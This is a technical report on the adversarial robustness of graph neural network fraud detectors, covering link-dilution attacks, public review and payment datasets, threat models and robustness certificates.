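# Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Fraud Detection on Review and Transaction Graphs

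## How graph-based fraud detection works and why fraudsters target it

Graph-based fraud detection uses the connections between records to find fake reviews, fraudulent accounts and laundered money. A platform or bank represents its records as a graph, with nodes such as accounts, reviews or products, and edges for the relations between them, such as a payment or a shared reviewer. A classifier then labels each node or edge as fraudulent or legitimate. In current research, the classifier is usually a graph neural network (GNN), which repeatedly combines the features of a node or edge with those of its neighbours.

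Fraudsters control part of a graph-based detector's input because they add nodes or links to the graph whenever they open accounts, post reviews or send payments. They can therefore look for a set of links that makes the detector stop flagging an account. A detector's adversarial robustness is how well its predictions hold up against such changes.

### From records to a graph

The same records can be used to build several kinds of graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) lists the common constructions. A transaction graph has accounts as nodes and payments as edges, a review graph links users to the items they reviewed, and a device-sharing graph links accounts that have used the same hardware. Two accounts may be linked in several of these ways, and a shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single payment, so many fraud models treat each type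 of link separately. The choice of links also determines what an attacker must do to alter the graph, since posting another review is cheaper than buying another phone.

Links matter because a fake review or a laundering payment can look ordinary on its own. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, studied this on Amazon with an unusually good source of labels. Research assistants sampled products from private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. This gave the team about 1,500 products whose sellers were known to have bought fake reviews, and they added 2,714 competing products for comparison. The typical seller in these groups refunds the price of the product after the buyer posts a five-star review, so the reviewer has a reason to make the review look ordinary.

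The team then linked any two products that had reviewers in common. Ordinary products draw their reviewers from millions of customers, but products that buy reviews rely on the much smaller number of people who sell them, so these products share reviewers and form dense clusters. A classifier that used only four measures of a product's position in this network reached an AUC of 0.890, where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen buyer of fake reviews above a randomly chosen comparison product. Metadata such as ratings and timing gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.874, review text gave 0.857, and all the features together gave 0.932. The network model caught 80% of the buyers and the text model caught 56%, but the text model raised fewer false alarms. The classifier was a random forest, not a GNN, so these results measure the information in the links but don't show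 how well a GNN would use it.

Payments have a similar structure, but no single bank sees all of it. Launderers pass money through chains of accounts at different institutions. Many of these accounts belong to money mules, who receive illicit funds and forward them for someone else, which distances the beneficiaries from the crime. Project Hertha, a joint experiment of the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, used synthetic data with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions to measure how much a wider view helps. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports that banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system working alone found 39%. Banks that also received the payment system's findings caught 12% more illicit accounts, which would put them at about 49%, and the gain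 rose to 26% for laundering patterns absent from the training data. The best models here were also not GNNs.

### One layer of a GNN

A GNN consists of a few layers, and each layer performs the same operation at every node. It collects the current feature vectors of the node's neighbours, condenses them into one vector, combines that vector with the node's own, and passes the result on as the node's new feature vector. The name for this procedure is message passing. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write the layer as

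$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}_1^{(k)}\,\mathbf{h}_v^{(k-1)} + \mathbf{W}_2^{(k)}\,\mathrm{aggr}\left\{\mathbf{h}_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\right\} + \mathbf{b}^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, and $\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$ holds its original features, such as the length of a username or the number of reviews. $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. Training sets the matrices $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$, which all nodes share. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero in every layer except the last, whose output has one number per class. The model assigns the node to the class with the largest number.

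The aggregation, written aggr, is the rule by which the GNN combines the neighbours' features. It works on each feature separately, and three rules are common:

- Sum adds the neighbours' values, so the result grows with the number of neighbours.
- Mean divides that sum by the number of neighbours. It preserves proportions and discards the count.
- Maximum keeps the largest value and ignores how many neighbours share it.

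A change to the links affects the formula only through the aggregation term, and the node's own features still contribute through $\mathbf{W}_1$. However, after $k$ layers a node's vector depends on nodes up to $k$ links away, so in a deeper model an attacker may be able to change a prediction from further away, without altering the node itself.

### What five new links do

Suppose a fraud node has four neighbours, each with a suspicion score of 0.9 from the previous layer, so the mean is 0.9. If the fraudster links the node to five innocuous neighbours that score 0.1, the mean falls to (4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 9 = 4.1 / 9, or about 0.46. A detector that flags nodes with a mean of 0.5 or above no longer flags this one, even though all its suspicious links remain. Five is the smallest number of new links that works, because four would leave the mean at exactly 0.5.

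The same links have a different effect under the other two rules. The sum rises from 3.6 to 4.1, and the maximum stays at 0.9. It would be easy to conclude that sum and maximum are immune to dilution, but that holds only while suspicion is the sole feature. Feature vectors in a real GNN have many entries, and some of them count as evidence of innocence. Suppose each neighbour also carries a legitimacy score equal to one minus its suspicion score:

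| Aggregation | Suspicion before | Suspicion after | Legitimacy before | Legitimacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the next layer subtracts legitimacy from suspicion, the five links change the verdict under both sum and mean. Under maximum, the first link produces a tie and the other four leave it unchanged, but a single neighbour with a suspicion score of 0.05 would break it. The effect of a new link therefore depends on the trained weights as much as on the aggregation rule. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, mean-aggregated GNNs were more vulnerable than the others, and in one case a single added edge made a mean-aggregated detector classify a fraud node in the Amazon review graph as legitimate.

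The example also indicates that accounts with few neighbours are easier to disguise. If a node has $d$ neighbours with average score $a$, and the attacker adds $m$ neighbours with score $b$, the new mean is $(da + mb)/(d + m)$. With the scores above, this mean falls below 0.5 when $m$ exceeds $d$. A new account with two incriminating links therefore needs three additional links, while an account with 200 needs 201.

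Public datasets already show some of this dilution. In *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) counted the fraudulent and benign neighbours of benign users in the Amazon graph, the YelpChi review graph and a third dataset. Fraudsters appeared mostly as neighbours of benign users with few links. Well-connected benign users had mainly benign neighbours, and Song and colleagues argue that a fraudster who links to one of them stays hidden because the many benign messages outweigh the fraudulent one. An ordinary GNN makes this worse because it works best when linked nodes are similar and smooths away their differences when they are not. Detectors designed to counter camouflage try to select which neighbours to rely on.

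### Why the detector attracts attackers

The first reason is money. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on large e-commerce platforms were fake, and that the text of fake reviews alone cost UK consumers between £50 million and £312 million a year. The estimated share comes from a classifier trained on the Facebook-group data and run on 2.1 million unlabelled reviews, so the classifier's errors carry over into it. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that financial institutions linked $312 billion in suspicious activity to suspected Chinese laundering networks from 2020 to 2024. That total reflects reported suspicions rather than proven crime, but even a small fraction of it would pay for many accounts and transfers made purely for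 disguise.

The second reason is that a fraud ring supplies input to the detector in the normal course of business, whereas someone attacking an image classifier has to get an altered picture in front of it. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, model node injection attacks, in which a gang adds new nodes, such as fake reviews under different user names, so that the detector classifies the gang's existing fraud nodes as benign. They consider this more realistic than changing existing links in the graph, which would require privileged access to the platform's data.

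Fraudsters also learn something about the detection rules when a platform removes a review or a bank freezes an account. If a filter picks up particular phrases, as He and colleagues point out, paid reviewers can stop using them. The Department for Business and Trade found review content less useful for detection because fake reviews have grown more like genuine ones. Payment fraud has shifted in a comparable way. Since 2020, European law has required strong customer authentication, a stricter identity check, for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) credits the rule with reducing fraud, but also describes newer schemes that target exempt payments or persuade the legitimate user to authenticate the transfer.

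Links plausibly resist this sort of adaptation better than text does. A seller can reword a review for free but cannot create a new population of people willing to sell reviews, and He and colleagues conclude that network features are costly to manipulate. Their argument is economic, and they did not test it with an attack. It explains why sellers struggle to get rid of the shared reviewers that give them away. It is weaker against added links, since the fraudster in the example above kept all four incriminating neighbours and still escaped detection. How much the cost of links protects a detector therefore depends on which links the attacker can add and how much they cost.

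### Evasion, poisoning, certificates and class imbalance

An evasion attack changes the graph or its features after training to alter a prediction. The five new links are an evasion attack because they change only the model's input and leave its weights fixed. A poisoning attack changes the training data to make the trained model err. A gang might link its fraud accounts to many accounts that the platform has labelled legitimate, so that in the next round of training the model learns that such links are harmless. On a platform that retrains often, the same links can serve both attacks, because those added to evade detection one month may be training data the next.

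Testers usually begin by attacking the detector themselves. A successful attack shows that the detector is vulnerable, but after a failed one, a better attack may still exist. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated perturbation budget, the number of changes the attacker may make, can alter a given prediction. In the example, suppose that the attacker can only add links, that no available neighbour scores below 0.1, and that the detector flags a mean of 0.5 or more. The fraud node then has a certificate for a budget of four links but not for five. Real certificates take far more work because the proof has to cover several layers and every permitted combination of changes. They also guarantee only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a fraud node that the detector has wrongly passed as legitimate can have a certificate too.

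Fraud detection suffers from class imbalance because fraud, the class that matters, is far rarer than legitimate activity. If 1% of accounts are fraudulent, a detector that labels every account legitimate is 99% accurate. Imbalance also hampers training because the legitimate majority dominates the total error being minimised, and a common remedy is to give errors on fraud nodes extra weight. Message passing adds another difficulty, since most of the neighbours available to any node are benign. The fraud rate also depends on what is counted. In the Project Hertha data, whose proportions the BIS Innovation Hub expects to be realistic, 1% of accounts but only 0.04% of transactions are illicit, so the illicit class is 25 times rarer for a model that classifies transactions than for one that classifies accounts. According to the European Banking Authority, fraud made up about 0.002% of the value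 of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion.

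## Choosing the test graph: Amazon, YelpChi and transaction datasets

Platforms and banks rarely publish the graphs they search for fraud, so most robustness tests run on a few public datasets. Fraud is much more common in these datasets than in Project Hertha, where 1% of accounts were illicit. About one in seven YelpChi reviews and almost one in ten labelled Amazon users are fraudulent.

In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) built the Amazon and YelpChi graphs from older collections of reviews, in the form that later work uses. They needed graphs with several types of link to test CARE-GNN, a detector that tries to keep a node's informative neighbours and discard the rest. Neither graph contains confirmed cases of fraud.

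### Where the labels come from

YelpChi consists of 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews from a collection that Rayana and Akoglu used in a 2015 study of opinion spam. Each review is a node with 32 hand-designed features. The 6,677 reviews (14.5%) that Yelp filtered out are labeled fraudulent, and those it recommended are labeled legitimate.

A detector trained on these labels learns to reproduce the decisions of Yelp's filter. If a paid review got past the filter, the dataset labels it legitimate, and a detector that flags it loses measured accuracy. A successful attack on YelpChi therefore makes the detector's output differ from Yelp's label, which usually, but not always, means hiding a fake review.

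The Amazon graph has 11,944 users who reviewed musical instruments, taken from review data that McAuley and Leskovec published in 2013. Dou and colleagues labeled a user benign if more than 80% of other customers' votes on that user's reviews were "helpful", and fraudulent if fewer than 20% were. They adapted this rule and took the graph's 25 features from *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2020). The rule measures how readers received a review, so an honest but clumsy reviewer can end up in the fraud class and a persuasive paid reviewer in the benign one. The labels in He and colleagues' Facebook-group data have a much firmer basis, because the sellers were openly recruiting reviewers, but they apply to products, not users.

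The voting rule also leaves 3,305 of Amazon's 11,944 users unlabelled, with 821 labelled fraudulent and 7,818 benign. Papers differ on whether to count the unlabelled users when calculating the fraud rate. Dou and colleagues exclude them and give a rate of 9.5% (821 of 8,639). *PREF-Gate* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of fraud detectors on three graphs, includes them and gives 6.87% (821 of 11,944).

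The second figure implies that unlabelled users count as benign, and the precision results in *PREF-Gate* support this. Each test set holds 40% of the nodes, and *PREF-Gate* measures precision among the 5% of test users that the detector ranks as most suspicious. On one split that precision is 0.9707, or 232 out of 239. Since 239 is 5% of 4,778, and 4,778 is 40% of the graph's 11,944 users, the test set must include unlabelled users. Flagging one of them counts as a false alarm, even though that user may be fraudulent. It is safer to keep unlabelled users in the graph, where they still pass messages to their neighbours, but leave them out of training and scoring.

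A more serious defect would be if Amazon's features also included counts of the helpful and unhelpful votes each user has received, because a detector could then work out much of the label without using any links. *PREF-Gate* reports an AUC of 0.978 on Amazon for a model that uses only features, which is consistent with such a leak, although good features could also produce it. A tester can check for the leak by fitting a decision tree with a single split to each feature in turn, on labelled users only. A feature holding the share of helpful votes would separate the two classes almost perfectly.

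### Six types of link

Each graph has three types of link, named after the two nodes and what joins them, so R-U-R joins two reviews by the same user. The counts and the final column below come from Dou and colleagues, and the average number of neighbours follows from the counts.

| Link type | What it joins | Links | Average neighbours per node | Share of a fraud node's neighbours that are also fraud |
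|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi R-U-R | Reviews by the same user | 49,315 | 2 | 90% |
| YelpChi R-T-R | Reviews of the same business in the same month | 573,616 | 25 | 5% |
| YelpChi R-S-R | Reviews of the same business with the same star rating | 3,402,743 | 148 | 5% |
| YelpChi, merged | Any of the above | 3,846,979 | 167 | 7% |
| Amazon U-P-U | Users who reviewed the same product | 175,608 | 29 | 19% |
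| Amazon U-S-U | Users who gave the same star rating within a week | 3,566,479 | 597 | 4% |
| Amazon U-V-U | Users with the most similar review texts (top 5%) | 1,036,737 | 174 | 3% |
| Amazon, merged | Any of the above | 4,398,392 | 737 | 5% |

Dou and colleagues describe the final column in two ways, and only the reading used here fits the numbers. If the column were the share of all links that join nodes with the same label, even random links in YelpChi would give a value of about 75%, because most reviews are legitimate.

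The two largest Amazon link types appear to have swapped names. Keeping the top 5% of text similarities among 11,944 users should produce 5% of 11,944²/2 links, or 3,566,479 after rounding up, which is exactly the count listed under U-S-U, the star-rating links. Anyone who assumes that an attacker can forge only one of these types should rebuild the links from the reviews, or at least avoid relying on the names.

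R-U-R is the only relation that mostly connects fraud nodes to each other. Under every other relation, a fraud node has mainly benign neighbours. Dou and colleagues read this as evidence of camouflage, but some of it must come from how they built the graph. R-T-R joins all reviews of a business posted in the same month, so a single fake review of a busy restaurant gets dozens of legitimate neighbours without any attempt at disguise. Adding one review also creates all these links at once, which complicates any count of the attacker's changes.

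Feature similarity does little to distinguish good neighbours from bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average feature similarity of linked reviews is 0.83 under R-U-R and 0.79 under R-T-R, even though the share of fraudulent neighbours falls from 90% to 5%. CARE-GNN therefore learns its similarity measure from the labels.

Fraudulent and benign nodes differ in how often their neighbours share their label, but an average over all nodes would hide this because most nodes are benign. In *Towards Anomaly-Aware Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning for Graph Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the share of each node's neighbours with the same label as that node, then averaged these shares separately for abnormal and normal nodes. The average was lower for abnormal nodes in every dataset they examined.

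The effect of a perturbation budget depends on how many neighbours the target node has. In the earlier example, an attacker had to add more neighbours than the node already had to pull the mean below the threshold. By that measure, five added links are enough against a review with two R-U-R neighbours but far too few against an Amazon user with 737. These counts are averages, and many nodes have far fewer links, so a test should report how many neighbours the attacked nodes have.

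### One name, several graphs

Two papers that report results on "YelpChi" may have used different graphs. Some differences are only in how links are counted. The released files store each link once in each direction, so R-U-R appears as 98,630 links instead of 49,315. *PREF-Gate* lists 7,739,912 links for YelpChi, which is twice the merged total plus one self-loop (a link from a node to itself) per review. The same calculation for Amazon gives 8,808,728, but *PREF-Gate* lists 8,847,096, so its merged Amazon graph has about 19,000 more distinct links than the original.

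The choice of link types has a larger effect. Dou and colleagues ran four general-purpose models on the merged graph and gave the three link types separately to the models that could handle them. Other work keeps a single type. With only R-U-R links, a review has two neighbours on average, and most neighbours of a fraudulent review are also fraudulent. On the merged graph, R-U-R makes up 1.3% of the links, and the detector's input from neighbours is mostly noise. We can therefore infer very little about one of these graphs from the results of link attacks on the other.

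There is also a smaller version of YelpChi, with 23,831 nodes and a fraud rate of 5.1%, which gives it about 1,200 fraudulent reviews compared with 6,677 in the full graph. One likely way to produce it is to keep only the R-U-R edges and drop every review left without a neighbour, which would remove the reviews of users who appear only once.

The fraud rate also affects the scores. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well a detector ranks fraud above everything else, and a random ranking scores roughly the fraud rate. That is 0.145 on the full YelpChi and 0.051 on the smaller version, so a score of 0.5 is a much better result on the smaller version. Certificates also depend on the fraud rate, in ways that accuracy figures do not show.

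### How much the links help

Changing a graph's links cannot affect a detector that ignores them, so it is worth checking whether links improve detection on the chosen graph before testing a GNN against link attacks.

Liu, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each node's own features, then trained the same network on those features together with the average features of the node's neighbours. They repeated this on five random splits of Amazon, YelpChi and T-Finance, a graph of financial accounts, with all link types merged. They also scored each node using only the share of fraud among its neighbours in the training set, and ran several GNNs designed for fraud or anomaly detection on the same splits. The table gives the mean PR-AUC of each method.

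| Dataset | Random ranking | Neighbours' labels only | Own features only | Own features and neighbour averages | Best specialised GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.069 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.870 |
| YelpChi | 0.145 | 0.276 | 0.525 | 0.614 | 0.734 |
| T-Finance | 0.046 | 0.818 | 0.721 | 0.810 | 0.867 |

On Amazon, including the neighbour averages lowers the score slightly, but by less than the score varies between splits. None of the five specialised GNNs beats the network that uses only features. Similarly, Dou and colleagues found in 2020 that the component of CARE-GNN that predicts a node's label from its features alone did about as well on Amazon as the full model. They attributed this to the features being informative enough.

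On YelpChi and T-Finance, the neighbour averages add 0.089. The gain on YelpChi probably understates what the links could contribute, because when the link types are merged, links between fraudulent and legitimate reviews outnumber the R-U-R links. PMP, the best GNN on YelpChi, treats neighbours differently according to their likely class and gains another 0.12. T-Finance stands out because the labels of a node's neighbours rank fraud better than the node's own features do.

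*PREF-Gate* also reports that its own detector scores even higher, with 0.909 on Amazon and 0.810 on YelpChi. This detector combines features, neighbour averages and the difference between them, but it also replaces the neural network with boosted decision trees, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the links. Separating the two effects requires testing the same trees with and without neighbour information. *GADBench* (2023), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in graphs, includes a random forest and an XGBoost model, each with and without aggregated neighbour features. These models take little compute to train and make good baselines for a robustness test.

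A GNN can also do worse than a network that uses only the node features. In *PREF-Gate*, CARE-GNN scores 0.381 on YelpChi, well below the features-only network's 0.525. CARE-GNN was designed for separate link types, but merging them does not seem to explain the low score, because its AUC of 0.765 on the merged graph is close to the 0.757 that Dou and colleagues obtained with the types kept apart. The general-purpose GNNs they tested did worse, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.56 on YelpChi when trained on 40% of the data, where random guessing would give 0.5. An attack on such a model reveals little, because the model barely detects fraud even without one.

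Given these results, a high robustness score on Amazon may mean only that the model learned to rely on features, while a low score may mean that it depends on links without benefiting from them. The mean-aggregated GNN of Liu and colleagues evidently used the links, since it classified an Amazon fraud node as legitimate after one edge was added, yet links bring no measurable improvement in ranking on this graph. The simplest defence against link attacks on Amazon is to discard the links, although that does not stop a fraudster from changing a username. A hardened GNN is worth deploying only if it beats the features-only model, and a test cannot show this without including that model. Discarding the links worsens detection on YelpChi and T-Finance, so these graphs are better for judging whether a defence keeps what the links contribute.

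### Payment and lending graphs

Review graphs cannot be used to test how well a detector handles money moving between accounts. Four other public datasets are closer to this setting, and they differ from one another at least as much as Amazon does from YelpChi. The table counts each link once, and the figures for DGraph and the IBM data are rounded.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Fraud rate | Label source |
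|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11,944 users | 4,398,392 | 9.5% of labelled users | Helpfulness votes |
| YelpChi | 45,954 reviews | 3,846,979 | 14.5% | Yelp's filter |
| T-Finance | 39,357 accounts | 21,222,543 | 4.6% | Expert annotators |
| Elliptic | 203,769 Bitcoin transactions | 234,355 | 2% of all transactions, about 10% of labelled ones | Elliptic, a blockchain analytics firm |
| DGraph | 3.7 million borrowers | 4.3 million | About 1.3% of labelled borrowers | Long-unpaid loans |
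| IBM synthetic data (small, higher-fraud version) | 0.5 million accounts | 5 million payments | About 0.1% of payments | The simulator |

Elliptic is the best of these for testing a detector over time. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Normalisation and Initialisation Strategies for Graph Neural Networks in Blockchain Anomaly Detection*, describe it as 49 time steps of about two weeks each, with links only between transactions in the same step. They trained on the first 29 steps, tuned on the next 10 and tested on the last 10, so the test transactions all came later than those the detector had learned from. *PREF-Gate* splits the review graphs randomly, which gives a model training examples from the same period as the fraud it must catch. Dang and colleagues' best GNN reached a PR-AUC of 0.668, and they attribute the limits on performance partly to drift in the behaviour behind the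 transactions.

Elliptic is also very sparse. A transaction has about two neighbours on average, so adding or removing one link is a large change. In addition, 77% of the transactions have no label, so if an attack routes money through them, the tester cannot tell whether the new neighbours are legitimate.

Each Elliptic transaction has 166 features, some of which are statistics computed from its direct neighbours, so even a model that does not use the graph receives information from the links. This complicates the best-known comparison on the dataset, in which a random forest reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.796 and a GNN reached 0.628. It also complicates attack tests. If an attacker adds a payment, the neighbour statistics of the transactions at both ends should change, so a test that edits only the link evaluates the detector on a graph that could not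 occur.

Methods that work on one of these graphs can fail on another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control*, found that several unsupervised detectors did worse than chance on Elliptic. They argue that detectors should rely on links more in some graphs than in others, since links can reveal a normal community in one graph and hide abnormal behaviour in another. Their own detector sets this reliance with a parameter from 0 (ignore the links) to 1 (rely on them fully), which they estimate from each graph's features without using labels.

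Unlike the sparse Elliptic graph, T-Finance is dense, with more than 1,000 neighbours per account on average. Its links carry more information about fraud than those of either review graph, so it is the graph to use for measuring what an attacker gains by diluting a suspicious neighbourhood and what a defence loses by deleting links. These measurements require substantial computing resources because the neighbourhoods are so large. Two of the five specialised GNNs in *PREF-Gate* produced no result on T-Finance, one because it ran out of memory.

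DGraph is useful for checking whether an attack or defence still runs on millions of nodes. Its links join borrowers on a Chinese lending platform to the people they named as emergency contacts, and "fraud" means leaving a loan unpaid long after it was due. Some links are easy to forge because a borrower can choose a contact by filling in a form, so the results do not carry over to laundering, where creating a link requires moving money.

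The IBM data allows tests that no real dataset does, because the simulator that generated the payments also recorded which ones were laundering. Every label is known, and a tester can follow a whole scheme from account to account to see whether an attack hides all of it or only one transfer. The task is to classify payments, which are edges, and laundering is rare enough to bring false alarms close to the levels a bank would face. However, real launderers may not move money the way the simulator does. A detector that withstands attacks on IBM's patterns may still fail on a pattern that the simulator never produced, so it makes sense to repeat the test on Elliptic, whose transactions are real.

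## Specifying what the attacker can change

Whether a detector is robust depends on what the tester allows the attacker to do. A GNN on YelpChi might withstand the removal of any single link but fail when a fraudster posts one more review. A tester therefore needs to define a threat model, which consists of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, before running an attack or computing a certificate.

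### The set of allowed graphs

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, describe the attacker's options as a set of graphs, and Liu and colleagues extend the set to cover changes to features. The original graph has nodes $V$, links $E$ and a feature vector $\mathbf{x}_v$ for each node $v$. An altered graph keeps the same nodes but may have different links $\tilde{E}$, neighbours $\tilde{\mathcal{N}}(v)$ and features $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_v$. It belongs to the set if it meets four conditions:

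1. $E \setminus F \subseteq \tilde{E} \subseteq E \cup F$. Here $F$ is the set of fragile edges. The attacker can remove any link in $F$ that exists and add any link in $F$ that does not, but everything outside $F$ stays as it was.
2. $|E \,\triangle\, \tilde{E}| \le \Delta$, where $\triangle$ picks out whatever belongs to only one of the two sets. Removals and additions together stay within the global budget $\Delta$.
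3. $|\mathcal{N}(v) \,\triangle\, \tilde{\mathcal{N}}(v)| \le \delta_v$ for every node $v$. No node loses and gains more neighbours than its local budget $\delta_v$ allows.
4. $\epsilon^{l}_{v,i} \le \tilde{x}_{v,i} \le \epsilon^{u}_{v,i}$ for every node $v$ and feature $i$. Each feature stays within its own range, and a range of zero width fixes it.

A prediction is robust if the detector outputs the same class on every graph in the set. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) defines a node's robustness radius as the largest global budget at which its prediction is robust.

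If $F = E$, the attacker can delete any existing link but add none. If $F = V \times V$, the attacker can add or delete a link between any two nodes. On YelpChi, $V \times V$ contains about 2.1 billion ordered pairs of reviews, so a budget of one permits about 2.1 billion altered graphs and a budget of two permits about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$.

Verifiers usually work with much smaller sets. Earlier exact methods handled only deletions to keep the problem tractable. Liu and colleagues' tool also handles additions, but in their addition tests on Amazon and Yelp, $F$ contained only one randomly chosen missing link per node. A node that passes is shown to be safe only against the sampled links, but a Yelp review has tens of thousands of other possible neighbours.

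The meaning of a budget can also depend on how a paper counts links. The conditions above count a link from $u$ to $v$ and a link from $v$ to $u$ as two edges, as do Liu and colleagues' edge totals for Amazon and Yelp. Under that count, removing a link in both directions uses a budget of two, and a certificate for $\Delta = 1$ covers only the loss of messages in one direction. For local budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann count the links that leave a node, while Liu and colleagues count those that enter it.

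None of the four conditions covers node injection, because the altered graph keeps the same nodes. A tester can still model it by adding isolated placeholder nodes to the original graph, letting their features vary widely, and including their possible links in $F$. An isolated node sends no messages, so it has no effect until the attacker links it to another node.

### Decisions the conditions leave open

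An evasion test compares $f_\theta(\tilde{G}, t)$ with $f_\theta(G, t)$ for a target node $t$ and fixed weights $\theta$. A poisoning test takes far more computation, because each candidate change requires retraining the model. Choi and colleagues choose evasion as the more realistic setting, arguing that poisoning a large training set takes a lot of resources. That reasoning fits a one-off attacker, but it is less convincing on a platform that retrains often, where links added for evasion become training data anyway.

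The attacker may edit existing links or inject new nodes. Choi and colleagues define injection by requiring every new link to touch at least one new node, and they set separate budgets for nodes and links. Both budgets grow with the size of the fraud gang's existing neighbourhood, up to a limit, because a larger gang has more resources. On YelpChi, the budgets average about 25 new reviews and 2,120 new links, or 83 links per review.

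If the attacker is a gang instead of one fraudster, attack results for single nodes can overstate what the gang can do. Suppose an attacker can hide any one of ten accounts by adding one link. Testing each account separately gives ten successes at $\Delta = 1$, but hiding all ten at once may take ten different links. Certificates for single nodes, however, can be combined. If the detector flags all ten accounts and each prediction has a certificate for the same set of graphs, no graph in that set hides any of them.

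The attacker's knowledge matters for attacks but not for certificates, which cover every allowed graph. A white-box attacker knows the detector's weights, while a black-box attacker does not and often trains a surrogate, a substitute model that approximates the detector. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack whose surrogate learns from public account attributes and links. Such access is plausible for review sites, where anyone can read the reviews and, as Dou and colleagues point out, fraudsters can probe the graphs that defenders use. A launderer sees much less of a bank's payment graph.

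An attacker may want the detector to pass fraud as benign or to flag an honest user as a fraudster. The definition of robustness covers both goals because it rules out any change of class, but what the attacker can change depends on the goal. A fraudster can edit the text and star rating of their own fake review. A rival who wants the platform to remove an honest review cannot edit it and can only give it suspicious neighbours, for instance by posting obvious fakes about the same restaurant. The two goals therefore need different fragile edges and feature ranges, and a single robustness rate for both does not show which kind of error the attacker can cause.

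### When one action changes forty links

YelpChi's R-T-R links join all reviews of the same business in the same month. If a restaurant already has 40 reviews this month, one more review adds 40 links, so a certificate for $\Delta = 1$ does not cover it. Ten new reviews add 445 links, because they also link to one another. Editing a review can also change many links, because R-S-R links join reviews of the same business that give the same star rating. If the business has 100 other five-star reviews and 30 four-star reviews, lowering one rating from five stars to four removes 100 links and adds 30.

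Raising the budget to 40 would cover the links of that one review. But because the budget doesn't restrict where links go, it would also permit 40 unrelated links scattered across the graph, which no review could create.

R-U-R links, which join reviews by the same user, are a more extreme case. Liu and colleagues used only these links for Yelp. If one user wrote reviews A, B and C, all three are linked to each other. Removing only the link between A and B would mean that A and B have different authors while C has the same author as both. Adding a link between reviews by two different users creates a similar contradiction, unless neither user has written anything else. Certificates on this graph are still valid proofs, but no reviewer could make most of the single-link changes they cover.

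Amazon's U-P-U links, which join users who reviewed the same product, allow a wider range of realistic edits. A fraudster can add exactly one link by reviewing a product that has one other reviewer, but reviewing a popular product adds many links. Text-similarity links join the 5% of user pairs whose reviews are most alike, so when a fraudster's edit pushes one pair into the top 5%, another pair drops out. The displaced pair may be two users the fraudster has never dealt with.

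Choi and colleagues' injection attack selects the links of each injected review, but in YelpChi those links are determined by the review's author, business, month and rating. Some injected reviews may therefore have sets of neighbours that no real review could have.

Payment graphs fit link budgets better, provided each payment is its own link. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) keeps repeated payments between two accounts separate. In the laundering data it uses, more than half of the connected account pairs have several payments, and these pairs make over 91% of all payments. In a graph with only one link per pair, deleting a link would erase the pair's whole payment history. The paper's budget counts redirected payments. Redirecting a payment removes one link and adds another, so it would count as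 two changes under the global budget defined above.

### Budgets in reviews, accounts and payments

A tester can avoid the mismatch by counting the attacker's actions. The first step is to list them, such as posting a review, opening an account or sending a payment, and to apply the dataset's own rules to work out which links each action creates or removes. The allowed graphs are then those the attacker can reach within a total cost $B$:

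$$\mathcal{Q}_B(G) = \{\, a_k(\cdots a_1(G)) \;:\; c(a_1) + \cdots + c(a_k) \le B \,\}$$

Each $a_j$ is an action that turns one valid graph into another, and $c(a_j)$ is its cost. If every action costs one, $B$ is the number of reviews or payments. Costs can differ between actions because a verified account is harder to obtain than a review.

This is feasible on YelpChi even without the original review records. R-T-R joins all reviews of the same business posted in the same month, so each connected R-T-R group should correspond to one business and month. Each R-S-R group should correspond to one business and rating. A new review that copies an existing review's business, month and rating gets all of that review's R-T-R and R-S-R neighbours, plus a link to the review itself.

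For very small budgets, the tester can try every possible attack. On a site with 200 businesses and five possible ratings, one review posted this month from a new account has 1,000 combinations of business and rating. If the tester fixes the review's features, running the detector on all 1,000 graphs gives an exact answer. Two reviews have about 500,000 combinations and three have 167 million, so trying them all soon becomes impractical, and sooner still if the features can vary.

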